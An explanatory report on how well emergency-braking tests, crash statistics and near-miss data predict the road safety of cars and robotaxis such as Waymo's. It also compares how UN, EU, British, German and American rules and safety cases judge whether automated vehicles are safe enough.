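The ratio is 58 per cent lower for cars with AEB. Part of that gap exists because cars with AEB tend to be newer, and newer cars crash less anyway. After adjusting for model year, the driver's age, the weather and other factors, PARTS estimated the reduction at 49 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48 to 50.

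The crash-based method would overstate the benefit if sudden automatic braking caused more cars to be hit from behind. If AEB raised that risk by 5 per cent, the true reduction would be 46 per cent. Another PARTS study avoided this problem by using the mileage of individual cars. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, that study found a 50 per cent reduction, compared with 48 per cent from the crash-based method. Car makers help to direct PARTS, but IIHS (2022) also reports a 50 per cent reduction.

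AEB also seems to make the crashes it doesn't prevent less severe. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) reports a 49.1 per cent reduction in all rear-end crashes and a 55.3 per cent reduction in those with a moderate or worse injury. If both figures hold for the same cars, a rear-end crash that still happens is about 12 per cent less likely to cause such an injury. This supports Waymo's general point about Santa Monica, that braking can help even when it doesn't prevent a collision.

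Automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduces rear-end crashes, the type it is meant to prevent, by about half. But rear-end crashes are only about a third of American police-reported crashes, and 7 per cent of fatal ones. If every car had AEB and it had no effect on other crashes, the total number of police-reported crashes would fall by about a sixth.

### Cars that pass and cars that fail

Those figures compare cars that have AEB with cars that don't. To find out whether test scores predict crashes, we need to compare cars whose AEB did well in tests with cars whose AEB did badly. PARTS came closest to this, using two tests from the New Car Assessment Program, NHTSA's program for rating new cars. In one, the driver starts to brake and the car has to help. In the other, the car is going 45 mph behind a vehicle going a steady 20 mph and has to brake by itself, but it can hit the vehicle and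 still pass if it has slowed enough.

Models that failed either test prevented a smaller share of rear-end crashes on the road than AEB-equipped cars in general. This is the most direct evidence that track results carry over to the road, but the car makers supplied the test results, and PARTS counted a model as failing if any version of it failed. Models with no test results did better than average, which suggests the groups differed in ways unrelated to the tests. PARTS advises caution about the untested group. It also keeps its results anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether a particular high-scoring car crashes less.

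The PARTS finding is also a good reason to distrust a car that fails, but it is weaker evidence on whether the best of the passing cars is safer than the worst.

Large pickups fit the same pattern. Claims Journal's *Cargo Vans, Work Pickups Struggled in IIHS Crash Avoidance Tests* (2026) reports that marginal and poor ratings were common among cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups. PARTS had already found no statistically significant reduction in rear-end crashes for heavy-duty pickups with AEB. Poor test scores coincide with a weak crash record for these pickups, though the tested vehicles may have had newer systems than those in the crash data. Weight may partly explain both results. Even without the heavy-duty pickups, PARTS found AEB about 4 per cent less effective for each extra 1,000 pounds in a vehicle's weight rating.

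The tests look less useful as a guide to progress over time. *Automatic Emergency Braking*, from the American motorists' association AAA, reports that 2024 models avoided every forward collision in tests at up to 35 mph, while models from 2017 and 2018 avoided 51 per cent. On the road, PARTS found that AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 46 per cent for model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 per cent for 2021 to 2023. Failures in these track tests therefore disappeared, while the share of rear-end crashes that AEB did not prevent fell from 54 to 48 per cent, or by a ninth. The model years don't match exactly, and AAA can only have tested a few cars, but the track results would still have suggested a far larger improvement on the road.

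### Pedestrians in the dark

Pedestrian AEB, which brakes for people on foot, has a smaller and less certain effect. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS studied models on which it was optional, to compare otherwise identical cars with and without it. According to an IIHS petition (IIHS, 2022), she compared pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle, allowing for the driver's age and gender, the state, the year and the quality of the headlights. She also used a crash-ratio method like that of PARTS. IIHS's *Designers must make vehicles safe for everyone not just drivers and passengers* reports a 27 per cent reduction in pedestrian crashes.

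PARTS found a reduction of only 9 per cent, with an interval from 3 to 14. One reason may be that PARTS included cyclists and people on scooters, whom some of the systems can't detect well. But even if the systems prevented 27 per cent of pedestrian crashes and no others, the average would fall to 9 per cent only if pedestrians were a third of the people hit, which seems too low. The adjustment for other differences between the cars matters more. It removes about two thirds of the reduction in the raw PARTS counts, which was 26 per cent, close to the IIHS figure. The true effect is probably above zero, but the estimate of its size depends a lot on the statistical method.

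The clearest gap between track results and real crashes appeared at night. IIHS introduced a pedestrian test in 2019 and ran it only in daylight. Its study of real crashes then found no difference in pedestrian crash rates between cars with and without pedestrian AEB on unlit roads at night. About three quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen at night, which the test did not cover.

This should not have been a complete surprise. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Says Pedestrian Detection Systems ‘Perform Inconsistently’* describes early AAA tests in which no system reacted to an adult pedestrian at night.

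IIHS responded with a night-time test. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports on the first 23 vehicles, which faced an adult crossing the road and an adult walking along its edge, in light no brighter than a full moon. The published totals are enough to work out how the daytime ratings compared with the night-time ones:

| Daytime rating | Superior or advanced at night | Basic or no credit at night |
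|---|---|---|
| Superior or advanced | 11 | 8 |
| Lower | 0 | 4 |

All four vehicles that did badly by day also did badly at night, but so did 8 of the 19 that did well by day. As with the PARTS results, a bad score was more predictive than a good one. The table slightly overstates the link between day and night results, because three Volkswagens had radar-only systems and IIHS calculated their night ratings from their daytime results.

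The daytime test includes a child who darts out from behind two parked cars, much as the girl did in Santa Monica. According to IIHS's *New ratings address pedestrian crashes*, cars approach the child at 12 and 25 mph and score points for how much they slow down over five runs. IIHS left this scenario out of the night test because few children die as pedestrians at night. That is sensible, but it means the night score can't show how a car would react to a child on a dark street. IIHS combined the day and night tests into one programme in 2024.

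### Higher speeds and turning vehicles

The old IIHS test for rear-end crashes had a similar gap. Cars approached a stationary vehicle at 12 and 25 mph. David Kidd found in national data for 2016 to 2019 that only about 3 per cent of police-reported rear-end crashes, and 1 per cent of fatal ones, involved a car approaching a stationary vehicle on a road with a speed limit of 25 mph or less.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents about half of rear-end crashes, most of them on faster roads, so a narrow test can still encourage makers to build something widely useful. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) designed its test, it checked that the systems that did best at 12 and 25 mph also did best at higher speeds. But once about 85 per cent of 2022 models had earned the top rating, the test could no longer predict which cars would crash, because so many cars had the same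 score.

IIHS replaced the test in 2024. According to AutoConnectedCar's *More Vehicles Safer with Collision Mitigation at Higher Speeds* (2025), the new test runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph and adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. A motorcycle or large truck was the struck vehicle in over 40 per cent of fatal rear-end crashes, and PARTS found AEB less effective against them, although its samples were small. Kidd calculated that a test at up to 45 mph would be relevant to 43 per cent of police-reported rear-end crashes but only 12 per cent of fatal ones.

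IIHS reports that AEB helps less when one of the vehicles is turning, and PARTS found it less effective at intersections. AAA's *Braking Bad* (2022) reports that side-on collisions and left turns across oncoming traffic accounted for 39.2 per cent of deaths in crashes between two passenger vehicles from 2016 to 2020, excluding cases in which the striking vehicle had first skidded or left the road. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (November 2026) reports that all four new models AAA tested avoided a crash in standardised intersection scenarios, but three crashed when another vehicle turned into their path.

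### Why good scores carry over only partly

Much of the gap comes from conditions that testers leave out. IIHS runs its pedestrian tests on dry pavement, and PARTS found AEB less effective on wet roads, on curves and in the dark. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined which rear-end crashes still involve cars with AEB, and found these cars overrepresented in crashes on curves, on wintry roads and with older drivers. This pattern could arise even if AEB causes none of those crashes. Suppose a group of cars without AEB has 90 crashes on dry roads and 10 on ice. If AEB prevents half of the dry crashes and a fifth of the icy ones, 45 and 8 remain, and the share on ice rises from 10 to 15 per cent. The pattern suggests where AEB helps least, although PARTS notes that it measured only an association.

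Carmakers also design for the tests. In April 2024, only 3 of the first 10 small SUVs did well in IIHS's tougher rear-end test. By February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles earned one of the top two ratings, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025). The two groups contained different types of vehicle, but such a large change in ten months suggests that carmakers were responding to the test. Better sensors would help drivers in many situations, but software adjusted only to brake sooner for the test's targets and speeds would improve a car's score more than its safety on the road.

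NHTSA is much less enthusiastic about the same technology. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the agency proposed in November 2026 to give makers until 2031 to meet a stricter AEB rule, two years longer than planned. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The rule covers speeds well above those in the IIHS test, up to 90 mph when braking for vehicles and 45 mph when braking for pedestrians, so makers can improve quickly on the IIHS test while making slow progress toward meeting the rule.

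Drivers also affect how well AEB does on the road. Some may turn it off, and others may trust it and pay less attention. The PARTS data showed only whether a car had left the factory with AEB, so the 49 per cent reduction in rear-end crashes reflects both the braking and any change in how people drove. Any carelessness AEB encourages has not cancelled out that benefit, but it may be one reason why the road results are worse than those on the track.

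### What carries over to a self-driving car

AEB is close to an ideal case for inferring fewer crashes from good emergency reactions. Similar people drive cars with and without it, and they meet roughly the same number of conflicts. AEB mainly changes the share of those conflicts that end in a crash, so halving that share roughly halves the crashes. An ADS replaces the driver, which changes both the number of conflicts and the share that end in a crash.

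That could make the link between test scores and crashes weaker for an ADS than for AEB. For example, a test in which another road user always starts the conflict can't show whether a car drives past stopped school buses. But the link could also be stronger. An ADS uses the same sensors and predictions to slow down early as it does to brake late, so a system that is good at one may well be good at the other. No driver can switch it off or stop paying attention because of it. Its operator can also keep it off the road in snow, where AEB works less well. We can't tell from the AEB studies which of these effects is larger.

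AEB in other people's cars could also affect a robotaxi's record. Red light cameras make drivers stop more suddenly, which leads to more rear-end crashes. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) finds that AEB reduces this side effect. AEB should likewise prevent some crashes into the back of a robotaxi that stops abruptly. Because rear-end crashes make up so much of Waymo's record, its crash rate could fall as more cars get AEB, even if its driving doesn't change. The rate for human drivers would fall too, which is a reason to compare recent figures for both.

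### Waymo's test and Waymo's record

Waymo is the only self-driving company for which both emergency-test results and road crash comparisons are available. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Waymo's driving system passed the company's own staged emergencies before driverless service began in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues later found that it crashed less often there than human drivers did. These results are consistent with the test predicting safety, but Waymo's cars could also crash less because they keep to the speed limit and have no drunk drivers.

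A correlation describes how two quantities vary together, so it takes several systems with different scores and different crash rates. For a true correlation r, the number needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level is roughly

n ≈ 3 + (2.8 / artanh r)²

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, a standard function on scientific calculators. A moderate correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 systems, and a very strong one of 0.8 about 10. So far there is only one to include.

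Data from more companies would not fully solve the problem if they all launched only after passing their tests. The evidence from AEB is useful partly because makers sold cars that had failed, so PARTS could compare them with cars that had passed. An ADS that fails may never build up a driverless record. It would be more practical for Waymo to publish each major software release's test scores and its injury crash rate over the miles it then drove.

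### Near-misses as a substitute for crashes

Near-misses on real roads are another possible shortcut, because they are much more common than crashes and, unlike staged emergencies, occur as often as the car's own driving makes them. They are useful for estimating a crash rate only if the number of near-misses per crash is fairly stable. The figures from Seacrist and colleagues' study of volunteer drivers show that it isn't:

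| Driver's age | Near-crashes per million miles | Crashes per million miles | Near-crashes for each crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–19 | 185 | 23.5 | 8 |
| 20–24 | 157 | 17.9 | 9 |
| 35–54 | 103 | 3.9 | 26 |
| 70 and over | 73 | 23.1 | 3 |

Among the three younger groups, those with more near-crashes also had more crashes. But drivers over 70 had the fewest near-crashes and almost the highest crash rate. Unreported minor bumps probably explain some of that. Even so, if an ADS had 50 near-crashes per million miles, the groups' ratios of crashes to near-crashes would predict anywhere from about 2 to 16 crashes.

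For a self-driving car, the ratio could lie outside that range. An ADS may brake hard, and so register a near-crash, when a person would have steered instead or noticed the danger too late to do either. A company that reprogrammed its cars to brake earlier and more gently would record fewer near-crashes, even if they came just as close to hitting someone. Measurements of how close the car came to the other road user, and how fast both were moving, would be harder to distort, but finding out how many such close calls amount to one collision would still require records of real crashes.

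## What do regulators and safety standards accept as proof?

Regulators often have to decide whether to allow a self-driving car before it has driven far enough to establish its crash rate. The international standard ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), describes two common ways to set a safety target for such a car. A rate limit caps how often the system may do something hazardous, such as once in a certain number of hours. A driver standard requires the system to prevent any crash that a competent and careful human driver could have prevented. ISO 34502 covers only motorways and similar roads, but lawmakers have used both ideas in rules for city driving.

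### How the two targets can disagree

A rate limit applies to a system's total crashes over the miles it drives, while a driver standard applies to each event separately. Suppose the limit is 1 crash per million miles. System C has 0.4 crashes per million miles, but a careful human would have prevented half of them, so C meets the rate limit and fails the driver standard. System D prevents every crash that a careful human could. It drives in dense traffic, where it meets 5 near-unavoidable conflicts per million miles and crashes in 30 per cent of them. That makes 1.5 crashes per million miles, so D meets the driver standard and fails the rate limit.

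Most people would be safer on a road full of Cs. But C's preventable crashes might all involve the same kind of person, such as wheelchair users, and the low total would hide this. Waymo researchers Favaro, Victor and colleagues (2023) similarly warn in *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* that relying too much on totals can conceal an unacceptable risk in particular situations, and they write that a company needs both kinds of target. Koopman largely agrees on this. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* he argues that blocking fire engines, passing stopped school buses and driving against the traffic are safety incidents even when nobody gets hurt.

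Rate limits are also hard to check. Favaro and colleagues describe a "credibility paradox" in which the figures for human drivers are poorest for minor crashes, where a company has plenty of data, and best for serious crashes, where it has very little.

Even a limit on one kind of mistake can take millions of miles to test. Betschinske and colleagues explain an example from another standard, ISO 21448, in which an emergency braking system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers hit the vehicle ahead. In the cities IIHS studied, human drivers hit the vehicle ahead 0.43 times per million miles, or once every 2.3 million. By the rule used earlier for deaths, a company would need about 7 million miles without needless braking to be 95 per cent confident of meeting the limit. The limit is strict because most needless braking doesn't cause a crash.

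### One cut-in under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 is the clearest example of a driver standard in law. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at up to 130 km/h, and hand control back to the driver when necessary. It took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it. Under the text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex gives two models of a careful driver as guidance on which collisions are preventable.

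Suppose a car is using such a system at 100 km/h when a vehicle doing 70 km/h moves into its lane, so the gap closes at 8.3 metres per second. In the simpler model, the driver notices the cut-in when the other vehicle has drifted 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and the gap shrinks by 9.6 metres in that time. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²), and the gap shrinks by another 7 metres before the two speeds match. The crash is therefore preventable if the gap was more than about 16.5 metres when the drift became noticeable.

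The main text of the regulation also contains a formula that binds the manufacturer. If the other vehicle holds its speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system has to avoid a collision whenever

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the closing speed, and TTC is the time to collision when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the line. In this example the limit is 0.69 + 0.35 = 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. Multiplying both sides by v gives the ordinary stopping distance for a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking of 6 m/s².

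The formula is slightly stricter than the simpler driver model. If the other vehicle takes 0.72 seconds to go from a noticeable drift to 0.3 metres over the line, the gap shrinks by 6 metres in that time, so the modelled driver needs 10.5 metres at that point to avoid a crash. If the gap is between 8.7 and 10.5 metres, the formula requires the system to avoid a crash that the modelled driver could not.

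The annex's other model describes a driver who anticipates danger. This driver also has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, but normally brakes at up to 4 m/s², and at up to 6 m/s² if the danger becomes acute. In the same example, the anticipating driver would begin to brake, very gently, for a vehicle moving into the lane as much as 94 metres ahead. The simpler driver sees no danger until the time to collision falls below 2 seconds, which here means a gap of about 17 metres. By braking sooner, the anticipating driver can avoid a crash in some cut-ins where the simpler driver can't. The choice of model can therefore determine whether a cut-in crash counts as preventable, much as the choice of reference driver mattered for Waymo.

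Both drivers also start from the speed the car had already chosen, as NIEON does. A separate clause requires "anticipatory behaviour" when a critical situation could develop, and gives pedestrians as an example, but it sets no number. Another clause requires the system, at up to 60 km/h, to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of the middle of the car at no more than 5 km/h, a walking pace. That requirement would not cover a child running out from behind an SUV, because the child is hidden at first and moving faster than a walk, even though the car in Santa Monica was doing only 27 km/h, well within the speed limit in the clause. The clause shows how narrow a precise rule can be, although the regulation was never meant for streets like that one.

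### Careful drivers in European and British law

The European Union's rule for approving vehicles that need no driver, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, uses much of the same wording. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares it with UN, German and British law. Both the EU and UN rules define a risk as unreasonable if the "overall level of risk" is higher than in a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. This definition mixes the two kinds of target, because an overall level of risk is a rate, while the careful driver is a standard for judging single events. A manufacturer that applied the definition literally would need a figure for the crash rate of careful drivers, and nobody has one.

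The EU rule avoids this by letting manufacturers use accident statistics. Its indicative figure is one death per 10 million hours of operation. For a fleet that averages 20 mph, that is one death in 200 million miles, less than half the American rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it met the figure, the fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death, more than twice as far as Waymo's cars had driven by the end of June 2026. No company could do that before its cars were approved, so in practice manufacturers would have to rely on predictions.

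German law is less consistent, as Nolte and colleagues show. One provision requires the authorities to withdraw a permit if they can't rule out hazards to life and limb. Another accepts the level of risk typical of local traffic, and a third calls for tests showing that the vehicle is safer than human drivers. Read literally, the first provision would ban every self-driving car, because a single unlucky crash is enough to prove that a hazard exists.

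Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Nolte and colleagues found it the most consistent of the laws they reviewed, although it doesn't define safety or risk. The Act also requires a car to travel legally, with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so a fleet that kept passing stopped school buses could fail the Act's standard even if it never hit anyone.

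The act requires ministers to set out the details in a statement of safety principles. The government called for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned to have the whole act in force in the second half of 2027. The principles will matter more than the phrase in the act. The Santa Monica collision could count as unpreventable if they describe a careful driver only by reaction time and braking, but it might well count as preventable if they also cover how fast such a driver passes a school at drop-off time.

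### The UN's new rules

In June 2026, UNECE's forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the other is a parallel Global Technical Regulation that other countries can build into their own law.

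According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the draft technical regulation emphasises a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by several kinds of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the other main requirements: a system for managing safety inside the company; tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads; and monitoring after the cars are in service. S&P Global reports that a car must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver, so that standard remains part of the safety case.

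The UN Regulation is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to governments on 30 July, and it becomes law unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. Connected Automated Driving had expected it to take effect in about a month, according to its *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

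### American investigations after the fact

The United States endorsed the new rules, but car makers there certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency has to approve an ADS before it carries passengers. Some states, including California, require permits. The main federal check comes after the vehicles are in use, when NHTSA investigates a possible defect and presses for a recall if it finds one.

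NHTSA's opening notice for the Santa Monica investigation lists one crash and one injury, but the investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles because they all ran the same system. A crash rate also can't show whether the software used "appropriate caution". Waymo could have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still have software that approaches schools too fast, just as a car model with an excellent safety record can have a faulty airbag.

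This approach lets investigators study real events and ask the company for video and driving data that the public never sees. But an investigation starts only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed, as the media did with the first school-bus violation. American law also gives companies no clear way to prove in advance that their cars are safe, which is perhaps one reason they publish their own comparisons after a collision.

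### What goes into a safety case

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes "safe enough" as an argument instead of a number, and names two standards for building that argument, UL 4600 and PAS 1881. The argument starts from a broad claim, for example that a robotaxi is acceptably safe on certain streets at certain hours. Engineers break this claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence.

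Waymo has published the twelve criteria that form the branches of its own safety case. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, explain what the company checks before it releases new software. The kinds of evidence most relevant here support quite different claims:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staged emergencies | The car responds well enough, compared with a reference driver, when others start a conflict | How often it gets into conflicts |
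| Observed and simulated crash rates | It crashes less often than comparable human drivers | Rare failures and faults in new software |
| Tests of traffic rules | It obeys the law in the situations tested | Situations nobody thought to test |
| Hazard analysis | Engineers have found the foreseeable causes of harm and reduced them | Causes they did not foresee |
| Incident reviews | The company notices new problems and acts on them | Problems that haven't yet caused an incident |

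According to Favarò and colleagues, no single criterion is enough for approval, and none automatically outranks the others. Waymo's safety board can approve new software for fewer miles, for certain cities or for a few cars at first, which limits the harm if the predictions are wrong.

### Where a well-handled emergency fits

A good reaction on the road would only slightly support the claim about emergencies, because Waymo evaluates that claim across groups of scenarios. The reaction could be more useful as a check on the simulator. If engineers replayed the Santa Monica collision in simulation and the car also slowed from 17 to 6 mph, they would have one more reason to trust the results of thousands of other simulated emergencies. If the simulated car stopped in time, they would have found an error that made the test results too good.

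In most other branches of the safety case, the same event would count as a problem to investigate. It would add one to the crash count and be included in the review of how the car behaves around pedestrians. Favaro and colleagues also describe how Waymo looks for minor events that could have been serious under slightly different conditions. Assuming the car in Santa Monica braked at 8 m/s², it would have hit the child at about 11 mph instead of 6 if she had appeared one metre closer, and at about 14 mph if she had appeared two metres closer. A company that followed this method would treat the collision as a reason to reconsider the approach speed, regardless of what it said publicly about the braking.

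A single event can also count more against a release than for it. Favarò and colleagues write that one event can block an entire deployment or restrict one already under way, and that both have happened. They describe no case in which one good event got a release approved, and their criteria wouldn't allow it. This is reasonable, because one failure can refute a claim such as "the car always stops for a school bus", which no single success can prove.

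### Can a company argue its way to approval?

The most serious complaint about safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe, so they may collect evidence for that conclusion and stop looking for evidence against it. This failure contributed to the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe, treated the work as a paperwork exercise and missed the key dangers.

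According to Favarò and colleagues, the safety experts who wrote Waymo's safety case were independent of those who developed and ran its tests, and another reviewer checked the work for bias. Waymo also sets its targets before each evaluation, so nobody can lower them after seeing the results. These precautions are sensible, but that reviewer is also internal. Outsiders can see that Waymo compares its cars with a reference driver in each group of emergencies, but the paper doesn't include the score Waymo requires.

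A long list of criteria doesn't guarantee safety either. Waymo published twelve criteria in May 2025, including one on obeying traffic rules, and three months later released the software that led to the school-bus recall. The criterion was the right one, but whatever tests Waymo used for it didn't catch the fault.

Still, the alternatives can also be used to persuade. Waymo's post about Santa Monica compared only impact speeds. A proper safety case would need a separate claim about driving near schools, and a critic could ask to see the evidence for it. A company can still be dishonest in a safety case, but the format makes missing claims or evidence easier to spot, at least for anyone allowed to read the whole document.

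### Can regulators check the argument?

A regulator would normally do this, but may not have the staff or knowledge. Nolte and colleagues list technical expertise among the main challenges for authorities that have to approve automated vehicles in advance. Under Regulation 157, the authority uses "targeted spot checks and tests" to judge whether the manufacturer's argument is strong enough, while the manufacturer stays responsible for the vehicle's safety.

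Spot checks usually catch widespread carelessness but will probably miss a single fatal mistake. Suppose a safety case rests on 1,000 pieces of evidence and an inspector checks 50 of them at random. If 50 of the 1,000 are faulty, the inspector has about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one is faulty, the chance is 5 per cent. An inspector who knows which parts are likely to be weak will do much better, but that takes the expertise that Nolte and colleagues are concerned about.

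Regulators can check a safety case without repeating all of the company's work, however, by comparing its predictions with what happens on the road. If a company predicted 7 injury crashes over the next 10 million miles and its cars had 13, the authority would have good reason to reopen the case, even if it couldn't follow every detail of the simulations. This depends on companies reporting what happens and on authorities sharing it. In May 2026 Britain proposed an amendment to Regulation 157 that would require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The authority would then have 14 days to upload the information to a shared database, where regulators in other countries could compare it with the safety case they had accepted.
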